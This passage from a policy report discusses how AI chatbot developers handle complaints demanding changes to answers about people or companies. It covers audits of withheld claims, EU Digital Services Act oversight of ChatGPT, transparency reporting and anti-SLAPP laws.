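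Staff also need to review what the model leaves out, because people complain about false claims but hardly ever about facts they never saw. Someone with the power to restore withheld claims should regularly check a sample of refusals and blocked claims against the records. Giving each block an end date makes this easier, because the developer then has to justify extending it.

The developer could test whether legal pressure affects its complaints team by giving reviewers the same complaint and evidence, sometimes on a law firm's letterhead and sometimes in a plain email. If reviewers remove more true claims when the complaint is on letterhead, the developer has direct evidence of the effect of legal pressure without testing the model.

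### Outside audits and public records of demands

European law may soon require some outside auditing. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the Act covers and that it had passed the threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

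Services in this tier must assess the risks they pose to freedom of expression and information, and pay for independent audits every year. An auditor could reasonably examine whether complaints make ChatGPT omit true criticism, but nothing yet requires auditors to do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission's supervision begins.

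No major developer seems to publish how many demands it receives to change what its chatbot says about a person or company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the company's reports of child abuse material and government requests for user data, including 146 for the content of accounts in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 751,976 data deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. Neither page has a category for requests to stop a chatbot from giving a particular answer, whether the answer is false, as in Venn's case, or true, as in Tarnbeck's.

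The closest figures are in OpenAI's European reports. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from national authorities to remove illegal content or provide information that year. Separate tables count notices from users by the kind of violation alleged. Those totals may include complaints about reputation, but they don't show whether a complaint was justified or what happened to the model's answers afterwards.

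OpenAI also discloses in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it may block certain search results. People can appeal against action over their own content or activity, but that is little use to a homeowner, who has no way of knowing that a page about Tarnbeck's fine is missing.

Google does more, at least for its older services, sharing certain legal notices from many of them with the Lumen archive. The Berkman Klein Center's list of Lumen's other contributors includes Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, but no company whose main business is a chatbot. Sharing is voluntary, and Lumen doesn't check whether a notice is genuine or valid. A notice in the archive also doesn't prove that anyone removed anything. A log for chatbots should therefore record who asked for a change, which claim they disputed, what evidence they sent, and what the developer changed, if anything.

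Publishing every demand in full would hurt some of the people the process is meant to protect. A public entry about Venn's complaint, for example, would repeat the invented conviction, and another chatbot might retrieve it. The developer could name the companies whose demands it publishes, publish only the number of demands from private individuals in each category, and give an auditor access to the full records.

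### Laws against abusive suits

A developer can more easily refuse a bad demand if the lawsuit behind it would fail quickly and the other side would have to pay the legal costs. Anti-SLAPP laws try to ensure this. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit intended to silence critics by exhausting them. Most American states have an anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one.

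The EU's 2024 Anti-SLAPP Directive lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant provide security for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive suits. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law, except Denmark, which has an opt-out, according to van Houtert and Pasqua's *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026). Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for anti-SLAPP Directive* reports that by the next day no member state had fully done so, and only France and Malta had partly done so. On 15 July the Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Ireland and Italy, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

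The directive covers only cases with a cross-border element, and Agence Europe reports that this limit excludes more than 90% of cases against journalists. The limit would hurt a large developer less, because a German company's lawsuit against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary would already be a cross-border case. But the local newspaper that reported Tarnbeck's fine could be left without protection, and if it deletes the article to avoid a lawsuit, chatbots also lose a source.

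It is also uncertain whether a model's answer counts as public participation by the developer. The Munich judges gave the opinion in Google's AI Overview less weight because it expressed nobody's conviction, and another court could apply the same reasoning to this question. If the directive does apply, it should help with Tarnbeck's demand about the fine, which the regulator's decision immediately defeats. It shouldn't help a developer that ignored Venn's evidence, because Venn's claim is well founded. It also can't help a developer that gives in to a letter before any lawsuit is filed.
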